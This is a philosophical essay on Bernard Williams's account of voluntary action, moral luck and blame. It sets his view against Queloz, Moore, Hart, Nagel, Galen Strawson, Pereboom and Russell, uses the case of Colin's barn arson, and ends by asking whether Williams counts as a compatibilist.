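Williams's definition seems better than Queloz's here. If Colin burned the barn to stop a wildfire from reaching the village, he would have an excellent excuse, though nobody had coerced him and it would be odd to say that he acted involuntarily. An excuse based on a threat can work in the same way, but it also depends on what the threat was. If the man had only threatened to slash Colin's tyres, people would blame Colin for giving in.

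Queloz can answer that coercion comes in degrees, and that a threat to someone's tyres hardly reduces his control. But we seem to measure how much control he lost by asking how reasonable it was to give in. If so, we have already decided how good his excuse is, and calling the act involuntary adds nothing to the excuse.

### When no act is voluntary

The superficial idea makes blame fairer but not completely fair, since Colin didn't choose to be a resentful man. Someone who wants blame to be ultimately fair, with all luck removed, will therefore demand more of a voluntary act, and Queloz finds two such demands. *Equal opportunity* requires that everyone have the same chance to act voluntarily, perhaps because the capacity comes with being rational. *Total control* requires that nothing outside a person limit or direct how she uses that capacity.

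Ordinary intentions, which upbringing and temperament help to form, meet neither demand. So anyone who insists on both has to suppose that people have another sort of will behind their intentions, one that their circumstances have not affected.

Queloz calls this a moralisation of psychology. Moral ideas always have some influence on how people describe the mind, and he sees no harm in that. He objects when people describe the mind unrealistically so that it can meet a moral demand. They may then have to revise their view of nature too, as Kant did, so that such a will can exist. People who can't accept Kant's revision are left with a concept that applies to no act.

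The deep concept of the voluntary cannot distinguish the Colin who took revenge from the Colin who was asleep, because it implies that neither acted voluntarily. People wanted the concept in order to draw that distinction, which made blame fairer, and they lost it by trying to make blame perfectly fair.

This is a good argument against requiring a will entirely free of luck, but some libertarians require less. Kane requires only that some of a person's choices were undetermined. If the brain contains the right kind of indeterminism, many acts could meet his requirement and others could fail it. Queloz notes that demanding undetermined choices can also deepen the concept of voluntariness, but that demand alone would not make the concept apply to nothing. Only scientific evidence could show that nobody's choices meet that demand.

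A sceptic can also keep the useful distinction under a different name. She might say that nobody acts voluntarily in the deep sense, but still treat arsonists differently from sleepwalkers, since a warning may stop an arsonist. Queloz has shown that she needs a superficial concept of the voluntary, but not that she would be wrong to have a deep one as well.

### Is the case against deepening only practical?

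Queloz describes his thesis as a contribution to "conceptual ethics", which asks what concepts we have most reason to use. One objection is that a useful concept may not be the one that matters. A jeweller with no diamonds might find it useful to call her best glass stones "diamonds" so that customers could tell them from the worst ones, but the customers still wouldn't be getting diamonds. Similarly, if Colin's will must be free of luck for him to deserve prison, our adopting a more convenient idea of the voluntary can't make him deserve it.

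Queloz partly agrees with the sceptic. He says that people who combine a deep concept of voluntariness with a modern view of nature are right to conclude that no act fits the concept, and that compatibilists are wrong to tell them otherwise. He thinks these people should give up the concept. But the sceptic will ask whether responsibility requires it. The Greeks held one another responsible without it, which is some evidence that it doesn't, but their practice may have been unjust, since whole societies can be unjust for centuries without noticing.

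Williams also argues that some deep notions make no sense. If nobody can coherently describe the power that Colin is supposed to lack, his lacking it can hardly make it unfair to blame him. This argument doesn't rule out every deep notion. Complete control over one's motives may be a fantasy, but we can understand what someone who wants it is asking for. Against a sceptic who says that people would deserve punishment only if they had such control, the case for a superficial idea remains mainly practical.

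### Can philosophers tell the law what an act is?

The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks that the truth about action matters to criminal law. In *Act and Crime* (1993), he uses the philosophy of action to defend several of its principles, including the rule that nobody is guilty of a crime without a voluntary act. Eleven papers on the book appeared together in the Penn Law Review (1994), followed by Moore's reply. One of them, Williams's *The actus reus of Dr. Caligari*, defends a more modest role for philosophy. *Actus reus* is the legal term for the outward part of a crime, as distinct from the criminal's state of mind. Dr. Caligari is a hypnotist in a silent film who sends a sleepwalker to commit murder.

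Williams agrees that philosophy can defend these principles against some sceptical attacks. But he says that the criminal law has "special aims and purposes", and that there is no reason to expect distinctions drawn for other purposes to suit it. Suppose a man standing in one American state shoots a woman in another, or gives her a poison that takes months to kill her. It is hard to say where or when he killed her. A philosopher can explain why, as she can with the question of when a man becomes bald. Most people don't need an answer, but a court may need one to establish whether it has the power to try him.

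Williams thinks Aristotle's advice not to look for more precision than the subject allows is good only for someone "solely interested in metaphysics". If a court has to draw a line that metaphysics doesn't supply, it must do so for reasons of its own, and these differ between branches of law. Criminal law usually has a stricter requirement of intention than tort law does, so no single account of voluntary action could suit both.

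Moore replies in *More on 'Act and Crime'* that Williams can keep metaphysics out of the law only because he accepts neither retributivism nor objective facts about what people deserve. Moore accepts both. He thinks the purpose of punishment is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, and that what they deserve is a fact, whatever anyone's purposes are. On his view, courts therefore need to know whether sleepwalking is really an action, because what a sleepwalker deserves may depend on it.

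Moore does not use metaphysics to settle every legal question. To decide how many offences a defendant has committed, he would count the wrongs rather than the acts, so someone who killed two people with one bomb could be guilty of two murders. But he does want courts to use the metaphysics of action to decide where and when a killing happened. Retributivism gives little support for this, because a gunman deserves the same punishment whichever side of a state line the killing was on.

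Moore has a better case about sleepwalkers, since it is natural to think that Colin can't deserve punishment for something he didn't do. But Williams's definition still lets us excuse Colin without deciding whether he acted. Dropping the match may have been an action, even a purposeful one, but he was not in a normal state of mind. *The Willed Trance*, a paper about hypnotised defendants, also rejects Moore's approach. It favours a proposal by the Law Commission of England and Wales that courts should ask whether a defendant had control of what he did, instead of looking for a volition behind it. It argues that control better explains why people usually regard acts under hypnosis as involuntary.

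### Why criminal law accepts excuses

Criminal law requires a voluntary act. Child (2020), in *Defence of a Basic Voluntary Act Requirement in Criminal Law*, traces this requirement to Hume and other eighteenth-century writers, and says that we punish people for what they have done, not for mere thoughts or character. Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind. It isn't obvious why either requirement should matter so much.

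In his last paper on the subject, *Moral Responsibility and Political Freedom* (1997), Williams distinguishes two meanings of "moral responsibility". In the first, it contrasts with legal responsibility and refers to cases in which people will criticise you but the state will not punish you. In the second, it refers to a way of assessing people that emphasises whether they acted voluntarily. A criminal court can judge a defendant's moral responsibility in this second sense.

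Williams thinks criminal courts should use this kind of assessment for the sake of political freedom. Citizens should be able to go about their lives "without the state's power being unpredictably directed against them". He does not think the reason comes from the idea of moral responsibility itself or, according to the summary in *Responsibility, Retribution and the "Voluntary"* (Duff and von Hirsch, 1997), from the purpose of punishment. Punishing sleepwalkers might deter people, if only by discouraging arsonists from pretending to have been asleep. Retribution doesn't have to be for voluntary acts either, as the Athenian penalties for accidental killing show.

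Williams takes this idea from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose essays appeared as *Punishment and Responsibility* in 1968. Hart compared the excuses in criminal law with the conditions that make a will, a contract or a marriage invalid. If Colin signs away his land while insane, or because he has mistaken the deed for something else, a court may refuse to enforce the transfer. Contracts and wills are useful to Colin because they let his choices shape what happens later. By accepting excuses, the criminal law gives his choices similar importance, because whether he goes to prison depends largely on what he chooses to do. Hart called this respect for a person as a "choosing being". It would be worth having even if determinism were true, since a man whose choices have causes still has reason to want them to affect what happens to him.

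But predictability is not quite enough. Suppose a law fined anyone who had an epileptic seizure in the street. Someone who had seizures every week could predict that she would have to pay, and could avoid it by never going out, but the law would still be monstrous. Hart can answer this, because he also says that people should have had the normal capacities to obey the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". But fairness then supports the excuses directly, alongside political freedom.

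Duff and von Hirsch have another reason to look beyond political freedom, because each has defended a theory in which punishment expresses censure. On such a theory, a state that punishes Colin for what he did in his sleep tells people that he deserves censure when he doesn't, and this would be wrong even if he had foreseen the punishment. The reason for excusing him can therefore come from the nature of punishment itself. Williams could reply that a state need not use punishment to express censure, but most modern states do. A man wrongly convicted of arson usually minds the disgrace as well as the loss of liberty.

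They also take up what they call Williams's "apparent belief" that people are, or should be, criminally liable only for what they do intentionally. As a description of the law, this would be wrong. In England, a man commits arson if he recklessly burns another person's property, for example by smoking in a hay barn when he knows the danger. Another man may go to prison for gross negligence even though he never thought about the danger. Neither man does the harm voluntarily on Williams's definition, though the smoker knowingly took the risk. Hart's principle, which he stated in an essay on negligence, covers both, provided that the negligent man was capable of taking care and had a fair chance to.

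### Strict liability and compensation

Some criminal offences require no guilty state of mind. Lawyers call this strict liability, and it is common where an activity is dangerous and it would be hard to prove what someone knew. For example, a driver with a faulty speedometer can be guilty of speeding however hard he tried to keep to the limit. But his driving must still be voluntary. If he sped because a first, unforeseeable seizure pressed his foot to the floor, a court would normally acquit him.

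Strict liability is easiest to defend when the penalty is small and people can choose whether to take part. Anyone who drives knows roughly what the legal risks are, so an occasional unlucky fine doesn't prevent him from planning his life. A long prison sentence for a faulty speedometer would be much harder to justify, on Hart's principle or on Williams's.

Tort law has to settle who bears a loss. Once the barn has burned down, either Colin pays for it or his brother, who owned it, does, though his brother may have done nothing wrong. Excusing Colin from punishment doesn't leave his brother with a loss in this way. Tort law often requires some fault before it makes a person pay, but courts usually judge fault by what a reasonable person would have done, not by what this defendant intended or was capable of.

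In the English case of *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), a man with severe paranoid schizophrenia came to his nephew's home with a can of petrol and set himself alight. He died, and the nephew was seriously burned trying to save him. The Court of Appeal held that the uncle had been negligent in spite of his illness. If he had survived and faced a criminal charge, he would have had a strong defence of insanity. The two results are compatible because the judges could hold the uncle liable without condemning him, and his household insurers had to pay the nephew's compensation.

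### How much freedom does the law presuppose?

These rules require that the driver had control of his car and that the arsonist intended the fire or knew the risk, but none of them requires an undetermined choice. Courts can investigate such things with ordinary evidence, like a text message about the barn or a medical history of seizures. They must usually decide yes or no, even when a man was only partly in control of himself, but a judge can take that into account in sentencing.

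In *Neuroscience, Justice and the "Mental Causation" Fallacy*, Humbach (2019) argues that the law still presupposes too much, because it assumes that wrongdoers deserve punishment on the grounds that their intentions and reasons cause what they do, whereas neuroscience increasingly shows that physical activity in the brain and nervous system produces human behaviour. But the two explanations need not compete, just as they did not for the friend who stayed in bed. A neuroscientist who explained how Colin's brain led him to the barn might strengthen the case that he burned it down intentionally.

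It is harder to say whether Colin deserves to suffer for his arson, and we can't answer that question with neuroscience. On Hart's account, the state may punish him because he broke a law that protects other people and had a fair chance to obey it. A retributivist has to add that he deserves to suffer, and so has much more reason to worry about the bad luck that helped make him an arsonist.

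## Is it fair to hold people responsible for what luck has made them?

Suppose a judge sends Colin to prison for four years for burning down his brother's barn. She imposes two years to protect other people and two more because she thinks he deserves them. Colin objects to the extra two. He says he burned the barn because he is a resentful man, and he didn't make himself resentful. It would be a poor answer to tell him that he is asking for ultimate fairness, which is an illusion. If nothing could make it fair for him to suffer, that seems to be a reason to stop making him suffer rather than to stop asking for fairness.

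This is the most serious objection Williams faces. He can explain why people came to want a kind of fairness that doesn't depend on luck at all, but the explanation doesn't answer Colin's complaint. Some philosophers also think Colin is appealing to a standard everybody already uses when they accept an ordinary excuse.

### Nagel on control and luck

The best-known version of that claim is in Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979), which began as a reply to Williams's paper of the same name. Nagel starts from the everyday thought that we can't morally assess people for what they can't control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the Control Principle. This principle seems to explain why you stop blaming your friend when you hear about the lorry. Yet we constantly judge people for things that depend partly on what they can't control. Nagel calls this moral luck and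 identifies four kinds.

Luck affects how our actions turn out. If a driver neglects to have his brakes checked and then kills a child who runs out in front of him, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will have little to blame himself for, although he was just as negligent. (Williams's lorry driver was not negligent, so Nagel doesn't count his case as moral luck.) Luck also affects the situations people face. A man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man, who lived harmlessly in Argentina, might have become such an officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930.

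Constitutive luck, as Nagel calls it, is luck in the sort of person someone is. An envious woman may congratulate her rivals warmly and never harm them, but people still think less of her for an envy she can't help. Finally, luck can affect the causes of the will itself. If earlier circumstances led Colin to choose revenge, even that choice was not fully under his control.

When Nagel subtracts everything that luck contributes, the area in which a person really acts seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". He still refuses to conclude that the Control Principle is false, because each time we notice a new way in which someone lacked control, the lack seems to matter in itself, not just because a rule says it should. He concludes that the difficulty arises from "the nature of moral judgment itself", not from an arbitrary external demand. If he is right, Williams can't attribute the difficulty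 to the morality system.

But ordinary excuses have another explanation. P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that we care about the good or ill will people show towards us. On this view, as Russell explains in *Responsibility After ‘Morality’* (2024), an excuse works by showing that the person bore us no ill will. The lorry excuses your friend because it shows that she hadn't stopped caring about her promise. Colin's childhood may explain his malice, but it doesn't show that he had none, so it isn't an excuse of the same kind.

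The two explanations agree about the lorry cases but not about bad childhoods. Nagel admits that our usual judgements come back "as soon as the argument is over", which somewhat supports P. F. Strawson. But many people will blame Daniel a little less for his punch when they hear how his father treated him, though the punch was no less malicious. Strawson thought a bad childhood mattered only if it had damaged someone's ability to take part in ordinary human relationships, and Russell points out that Strawson never dealt with Nagel's specific worries about luck. A lack of control probably often matters to some extent, but Nagel's argument needs it to matter much more.

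### The Basic Argument

P. F. Strawson's son Galen thinks that no possible history could give Colin enough control. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls his reasoning the Basic Argument and says that it works whether or not determinism is true. Applied to Colin, it runs roughly like this:

1. Colin did what he did because of the way he was.
2. To be truly responsible for what he did, he must therefore be truly responsible for the way he was, at least in certain mental respects.
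3. To be truly responsible for the way he was, he must have chosen to be that way and succeeded in making himself so.
4. But he could choose what to be like only if he already had preferences, values or ideals to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, he must be truly responsible for those preferences and values, so he must have chosen them too.
6. That choice would have needed still earlier preferences and values, and so on. He would have to complete an endless series of choices, which is impossible.
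7. So Colin is not truly responsible for the way he was, or for what he did, and nor is anyone else.

Williams would reject step 2, which Galen Strawson says is the step his opponents have to resist. Kane seems to accept it, and uses a similar regress to argue that some of our choices must be undetermined. Strawson replies that chance can't help make us responsible. If Colin tried to forgive his brother, and the attempt might have gone either way, he seems to have just been unlucky when it failed.

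Whether step 2 is true depends on what "truly responsible" means. Strawson explains the term with the story of heaven and hell. If people are truly responsible, it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some of them. Step 2 is very plausible on this definition, since it would be monstrous to torture a man for ever for acting on a temperament he didn't choose. Williams could then accept the whole argument, but he would add that Colin can be responsible for burning down a barn even if eternal torment could never be a just punishment for him.

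Strawson thinks most people do have the stronger idea. He describes a man who goes to buy a cake with his last ten pounds and finds someone collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. It seems completely clear to the man that what he does next is up to him. Strawson also reports that only two of his students rejected the Basic Argument in fifteen years. He denies that true responsibility is a local invention of Christianity or Kant, and finds it natural to suppose that Aristotle believed in it.

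None of this is strong evidence. The shopper feels free, but he needn't think he could deserve torment for buying the cake. Students may agree that nobody is responsible in Strawson's sense without ever having used the word that way. Aristotle thought that people help to form their own characters. But if Frede is right that Aristotle also held children and animals responsible for what they do, he can't have thought that all responsibility depends on helping to form one's own character.

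### Basic desert and the four murders

Derk Pereboom, another leading sceptic, makes his case without mentioning hell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes his definition of basic desert. In this sense, someone deserves blame just because she did something she understood to be wrong, not because blaming her will do good or because people have agreed to a rule that allows it.

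Gregg Caruso and Stephen Morris suggest testing for basic desert by imagining an all-knowing judge who deals with people after they have died, when nothing he does can protect, deter or improve anyone. If it would be right for him to treat Colin even slightly worse than Colin's brother because of the fire, Colin deserves that treatment in the basic sense. This is much harder to dismiss as a fantasy than eternal torment, because plenty of people would expect the judge to be at least a little sterner with Colin.

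Pereboom argues that nobody has basic desert if determinism is true. He describes four cases in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to deliberate, they make his reasoning more selfish, and he decides to kill White.
2. The neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. Years later, this leads him to the same decision.
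3. There are no neuroscientists, but Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way, before he was old enough to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and the past and the laws of nature lead him to kill White.

In every case Plum thinks about what to do and doesn't act on an irresistible desire, so he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly doesn't deserve blame in the first case. He challenges compatibilists to find a difference between any two neighbouring cases that could make Plum blameworthy in one but not the other. If there is none, Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth case either. Pereboom concludes that Plum is blameless in all four cases because factors beyond his control ultimately produced the murder.

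Some compatibilists are sure that Plum is responsible in the fourth case, so they insist that he is also responsible in the first, however odd that sounds. Others look for a relevant difference between the cases. One possibility is whether something bypassed the person's own judgement, which seemed to distinguish the real Luther from a Luther whom scheming princes had conditioned. But this test is difficult to apply to the second case, where Plum has reasoned in the same way all his life. He even acts voluntarily there on Williams's definition, because he intends to kill White and is in his normal state of mind.

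The neuroscientists may influence our verdict that Plum deserves no blame more than Pereboom allows. They are murderers themselves, and once we have blamed them we may feel that Plum deserves less blame. Newer versions of the argument leave such people out, but this also makes the verdict less clear. If a fever in infancy had given Plum the same selfish habits of thought, he would be much like anyone else with an unpleasant character, and it would not be obvious that he deserved no blame.

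### Levy's luck pincer

In *Hard Luck*, Levy (2011) argues that people can't become responsible for their characters through what they decide to do about them as they grow up. He calls his argument the luck pincer. When Daniel walked out of the course for people with violent tempers, he may have been expressing the traits he began with, which is constitutive luck. If not, something else determined his decision, such as his mood that day or what happened to cross his mind, which Levy calls present luck. Either way, on Levy's view, the decision can't make Daniel responsible for his temper, because, as he puts it elsewhere, "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck".

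The pincer threatens compatibilists as well as libertarians. Levy thinks libertarians could amend their theories to make them no more vulnerable to luck than compatibilist theories, but that compatibilist theories are already too vulnerable.

Hill, in *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, denies both of the argument's premises, holding that some morally significant acts involve neither kind of luck and that the two kinds don't always remove responsibility. Levy's own definition of luck lends some support to the first point. An unchosen trait that someone was always going to have counts as luck only if it varies enough among comparable people. Genius varies that much, but ordinary selfishness hardly does, and much wrongdoing requires nothing more unusual. A sceptic could stop talking about luck and say that people don't control how selfish they are to begin with, but that argument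 relies on Nagel's principle again.

### Must responsibility be perfectly fair?

Russell thinks sceptics have given up too little of morality, because they keep its standard and say that nothing meets it. He calls scepticism "the last gasp of the morality system", and in his later paper he suggests that one could see the sceptic as "wholly complicit" in morality's distortions. On Russell's reading, Williams rejects only the kind of responsibility that requires desert untouched by luck. In an interview near the end of his life, Williams said he wanted to make some sense of the ethical instead of "throwing out the whole thing because you can't have an idealized version".

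This diagnosis fits Galen Strawson well, because he demands self-creation from the second step of his Basic Argument. It fits Pereboom less well, because his definition of basic desert doesn't mention luck, and he argues that luck matters by describing what happens to Plum. Since he reaches the demand as a conclusion rather than starting from it, calling it a leftover from morality doesn't show where he went wrong.

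Watanabe argues that demanding perfect fairness also defeats the practice that lets us be partly fair. Robert Louden warned that separating ethics from free will would be "a disaster", because we could no longer convincingly tell people who are responsible from people who aren't. Watanabe answers that we can tell them apart well enough by asking, as we already do, whether someone acted knowingly and intentionally, and whether others persuaded him or manipulated him. As Queloz also argues, a condition for responsibility that nobody meets would make such questions useless.

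Watanabe gives the example of a man with ingrained racist attitudes, who may have no reason to stop making racist remarks and may be unable to stop. If blame required a real ability to act otherwise, nobody could properly blame him. Yet blame might give him a reason to change, just as your reproach led Tom to care about the dog. This shows why we might want to keep blaming him, but not that blaming him is fair. The argument also comes close to justifying blame by its effects, which Williams criticised compatibilists for doing. And a sceptic could tell the man what is wrong with his remarks without thinking that he deserves to suffer for them.

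There is a better argument in Williams's warning against concluding that there is no justice at all without ultimately pure justice. Galen Strawson says it is "exactly as just" to punish people for what they do as for the natural colour of their hair. But suppose one government imprisons arsonists and another imprisons people with red hair. Colin knew arson was a crime, had a fair chance to obey the law, and could offer any excuse he had in court. A red-haired man could stay out of prison only by dyeing his hair. The second government is plainly more unjust, even if luck lies behind everything anyone does. Strawson may mean only that neither punishment is *ultimately* just. If so, he leaves room for another kind of justice, the kind Williams thinks we should care about.

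### What the sceptics can still say

Sceptics can agree with almost all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of them would still restrain, rehabilitate and deter offenders, and they can accept Hart's point that people should have a fair chance to avoid punishment. But they object to the two extra years. Anyone who deliberately makes another person suffer owes a justification, and a stronger one if the suffering protects nobody. The judge can't defend the extra years as useful, because she did not impose them for that reason. She also can't argue that perfect fairness is impossible and she has to do something, because she could let Colin go home after two years.

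Someone who wants to keep Colin in prison for longer can't justify it by lowering the standard and still calling the result "desert", either. Williams could answer that desert never required self-creation, and that only people under the influence of the morality system think it does. But the person who wants the longer sentence would still have to say what desert does require, and why it makes Colin's suffering right.

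Williams cannot help with that. He was not a retributivist, and Moore complained about this. Russell lists, among the features of the morality system, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer as a matter of justice. When Williams explained why criminal courts should accept excuses, he appealed to political freedom. So he appears not to disagree with the sceptics about the extra two years.

Williams's account of blame also helps the sceptics. If the brutal husband has no internal reason to treat his wife better, anyone who blames him implies something false. Levy goes further and says it would be unfair to blame someone who unknowingly manages her moral beliefs badly, if she had no internal reasons to behave differently. He also thinks that blameless ignorance is much more common than philosophers suppose. Williams would still call the husband brutal, and need not agree that blaming him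 wrongs him. But since Williams says that blame often rests on a fiction, he should expect sceptics to ask why anyone should suffer because of it.

### Desert, or only a word?

Much of what remains is a disagreement about the word "responsibility". Sceptics deny basic desert but accept several other things that people call responsibility. They can say that the fire expressed the sort of man Colin is, and that his brother is entitled to ask him why he did it and to demand an apology if the answer is a bad one. Pereboom defends such demands on the grounds that they protect people, help to reconcile them and may improve the offender.

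Bruce Waller adds that people can take responsibility for something, such as organising a conference, without deserving blame if it fails. Most people would say the organiser doesn't deserve blame if a snowstorm kept the speakers away, and sceptics say the same even if the organiser was lazy. Telemachus, who left the storeroom open and had to make up for it, could be responsible in ways that a sceptic accepts. Since Williams thinks there is no single correct conception of responsibility, he can hardly object that these aren't real kinds of responsibility.

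But they do disagree about whether anyone deserves blame. Suppose Colin is dying in hospital, still pleased about the fire, and his brother comes to see him. The brother is angry, though his anger can no longer protect anyone or improve Colin. Sceptics think this kind of anger is unjustified, because it treats Colin as deserving it. If Russell is right, Williams rejects only morality's purified idea of desert and keeps the ordinary thought that we can respond to people for what they did, whatever the response achieves. The brother is angry because Colin did in fact burn down his barn out of spite and isn't sorry.

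Williams seems to have the better view of the anger. The brother can be angry without believing that Colin created his own character, and being told that Colin hadn't probably wouldn't calm him down. But if he asked a nurse to withhold Colin's painkillers because Colin deserved the pain, he would need the justification that sceptics have been asking for, which Williams doesn't offer.

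## Is Williams a compatibilist?

Williams gives no reason why Colin should suffer for the fire, but he doesn't join the sceptics in denying that Colin deserves blame, so it is hard to say whether he is a compatibilist. At the end of the Kansas lecture, he concludes that the compatibilists' project succeeds for choice and action, but not for our existing ideas of responsibility and blame.

Compatibilism is the standard label that fits Williams best, though not perfectly. He expects our ethical ideas to be consistent with any scientific explanation once we have revised them, but he thinks most compatibilists have tried to defend those ideas unrevised and have failed. He is not a libertarian, because he thinks nobody has the kind of freedom that morality demands. He is not a sceptic either, because he thinks blaming people often makes sense.

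If physicists proved that determinism is false, many libertarians would be relieved, and compatibilists would say that nothing had changed. Williams would agree that nothing had changed, but he would mean that our ideas of blame were as problematic as before.

So Williams is a compatibilist, but we learn little about him from the label, since even sceptics accept that people are responsible in some senses. Robert H. Wallace quotes Pereboom's worry in *The Tension in Critical Compatibilism* that "virtually everyone in the debate" would count as a compatibilist if believing in some weaker kind of desert were enough.

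### Why the specialists ignored him

Someone who asks whether the friend who stayed in bed would deserve blame if determinism were true wants a yes or a no. Williams tells her she is relying on a confused idea of blame, and she may well think he has changed the subject. Russell suggests this is partly why Williams and the specialists on free will had so little to do with one another. Philosophers who still accept the morality system are likely to feel that Williams bypasses their problem.

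Williams also worked differently from the specialists, because he came to distrust the "linear arguments" they relied on. He once wrote that a philosophical work may be unimaginative "because it is arguing with the wrong people".

The specialists had some excuse, however, because the Kansas lecture does not answer the consequence argument. According to Russell, Williams also never engaged directly with P. F. Strawson on responsibility, though he wrote a long review of Strawson's book *Individuals*.

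*Holding Quicksilver* (2026), in the Dublin Review of Books, remarks that books about Williams have appeared continuously since his death, which is unusual for an academic philosopher. It reviews one of the latest, *Bernard Williams on Philosophy and History*, a large collection edited by van Ackeren and Queloz (2025). Russell, who was Williams's doctoral student at Cambridge in the early 1980s, wrote its chapter on Williams and Hume.

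### Where Russell draws the line

Russell thinks that philosophers are wrong to divide the field mainly by whether people think determinism is compatible with responsibility. On his reading of Williams, it matters more whether someone accepts the aims of the morality system. By that measure, libertarians, sceptics and most compatibilists are on the same side, because they all think that responsibility must be safe from luck. They disagree about whether anything could make it so.

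Williams is on the other side, but he doesn't want to abandon responsibility. Russell reads *Shame and Necessity* as a vindicatory genealogy, an account of how an idea arose that gives us more reason to keep using it. Williams doesn't explicitly call the book a genealogy, and part of it undermines the idea of responsibility peculiar to the morality system by showing that the Greeks managed without it. But the book also shows why every society needs some way of combining cause, intention, state of mind and response. In Russell's view, this vindicates responsibility in general.

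Russell compares this with Hume's account of justice. Hume thought that because goods are scarce and people are only moderately generous, every society needs rules about property and promises. The rules differ from place to place, and no single set is the correct one.

The comparison is helpful, but it also suggests that the genealogy vindicates little. A tenant who learns why every society needs property rules has not learned whether her own landlord is entitled to evict her. Similarly, Colin's judge may understand why every society holds people responsible and still wonder whether four years is fair.

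### Hume on character nobody chose

Russell's distinction also divides compatibilists. Hume, whom many regard as a founder of modern compatibilism, is largely on Williams's side.

Hume thinks we hold people responsible by feeling approval or disapproval of their lasting qualities of mind. Choices, feelings and even gestures reveal these qualities, which people mostly don't choose. As Russell explains in his chapter for the collection, Hume thinks that things like age, sex, bodily condition and occupation form our characters, and that we have no more choice about how our minds are constituted than about how our bodies are. On this view, Daniel's temper is a fault in him, and other people may blame him for it however he came by it.

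Hume also denies any deep difference between a virtue like kindness and a talent like wit. He thinks the distinction is useful mainly because rewards and punishments can change how kindly people behave but have little effect on their wit. Williams admired this view, and in a note to the Kansas lecture he praises Hume's "striking resistance" to some central tenets of morality.

Russell says that Hume sees nothing unfair in blaming people for characters they did not choose, as long as we judge the character accurately and respond calmly. This is convincing if blaming Daniel means thinking badly of him, but less so if it means hurting him, because a calm and accurate judge could still send a man to prison for too long.

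Hume and Williams differ more about history. Hume emphasised how uniform human sentiments are, so he had less reason to ask whether his readers' ideas of blame came from one particular culture. He also presented his account of liberty and necessity as a "reconciling project", and suggested that the dispute had been merely verbal. A reader could accept his account without expecting to change her mind about blame.

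### Strawson on ordinary blame

Like Hume, P. F. Strawson makes feelings central to responsibility, in particular feelings such as resentment, which he calls reactive attitudes. We can criticise someone's resentment as excessive or mistaken, but he thinks our having such attitudes at all neither needs nor permits a justification from outside. He wants to learn what responsibility is from how people treat one another, and to ignore the confused theories about it. He counts libertarianism among these theories, so he can discard it and leave ordinary blame as it is.

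Williams thinks the confusion has affected ordinary blame too. He agrees that every society has reactive attitudes of some kind. But modern Western societies give blame and guilt an importance the Greeks did not, and he thinks people wouldn't do this if they were more honest about luck. Strawson conceded that his description might reflect "local and temporary features of our own culture", but didn't try to say which features those were. Russell concludes that Strawson's paper leaves open whether he was defending the morality system or only the need for reactive attitudes of some kind.

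This disagreement is partly about how much the morality system influences what people do. The survey of Utah students gives Strawson some support, since the strict standard they applied to responsibility in general seemed to matter little when they read about a murderer. Williams can reply that people sometimes act on such standards. For example, a judge who believes an offender could have risen above any upbringing may well give him a longer sentence.

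### R. Jay Wallace on obligation

R. Jay Wallace (not the Robert H. Wallace who wrote about Pereboom) developed Strawson's ideas in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). On his account, you hold someone responsible if you are prone to resentment, indignation or guilt when she breaches a moral obligation you accept. He thinks these responses can be fair even if determinism is true. He says explicitly that he builds his account from the concepts of the morality system, so he is a clear example of the kind of compatibilist Williams had in mind.

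Russell objects that this makes responsibility too narrow, because it leaves out positive responses such as gratitude and admiration. It also seems to imply that a society organised around shame instead of obligation would not hold anyone responsible. R. Jay Wallace also cannot use one of Strawson's best arguments, which is that if reactive attitudes are part of human nature, nobody has to justify having them. Wallace accepts that some cultures might not hold people to obligations in this way, so a sceptic can ask why ours should.

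That last objection is less serious than Russell suggests, because R. Jay Wallace can try to answer the sceptic by arguing that the practice is fair. The narrowness is harder to defend. If a close friend never visits you in hospital, you may be deeply hurt without thinking she had an obligation to come. Yet it would be odd to say you weren't holding her responsible for anything.

### Free-will pessimism

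Russell has built his own view on Williams's. Russell (2017), in *Free Will Pessimism*, starts from an argument against compatibilism that runs roughly as follows:

1. There are conditions that make a person free and responsible for an action.
2. There are other conditions that make an action subject to fate and luck.
3. No action can meet both sets of conditions.
4. An action can meet all the conditions that compatibilists propose for responsibility and still be subject to fate and luck.
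5. So the compatibilists' conditions are not enough for responsibility.

Most compatibilists reject step 4. Dennett, for example, describes a man who has thrown himself off the Golden Gate Bridge and wonders on the way down whether it was a good idea. Thinking can no longer change what happens to him. Determinism doesn't put the rest of us in his position, because what we decide usually affects what we do.

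Russell thinks this addresses the wrong worry. Daniel's decision to walk out of the course for people with violent tempers affected the rest of his life, but the worry is about what affected that decision, including a father he didn't choose. So Russell accepts step 4 and rejects step 3. Daniel can be responsible for walking out even though bad luck helped make him the sort of man who would. Russell calls this position critical compatibilism, and he calls the attitude that goes with it free-will pessimism.

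The pessimism depends on the belief that people are responsible. Russell thinks Daniel's sad childhood helped to make him blameworthy, which it could not have done if nobody were responsible. He finds the same attitude in Williams, who borrowed Nietzsche's phrase "pessimism of strength" for facing such facts without consoling illusions.

This is a strong argument against compatibilists who hope to keep luck out of responsibility. It doesn't refute sceptics, who can accept both step 3 and the conclusion. Russell traces step 3 to the morality system, but that doesn't show that it is false.

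Robert Wallace, who is sympathetic to Russell, raises a dilemma for him. Russell agrees with Pereboom that nobody has the control that basic desert would require, and Pereboom can agree with Russell that we may admire courage and protest to people who do wrong. Russell's view may therefore differ from scepticism only in name. But if Russell insists that people are responsible in some richer sense, it is unclear what he has to be pessimistic about. Someone who grew up without morality's hopes would have no reason to feel disappointed. Wallace points out that Ajax, though he laments what he has done, is startlingly composed when he decides to die.

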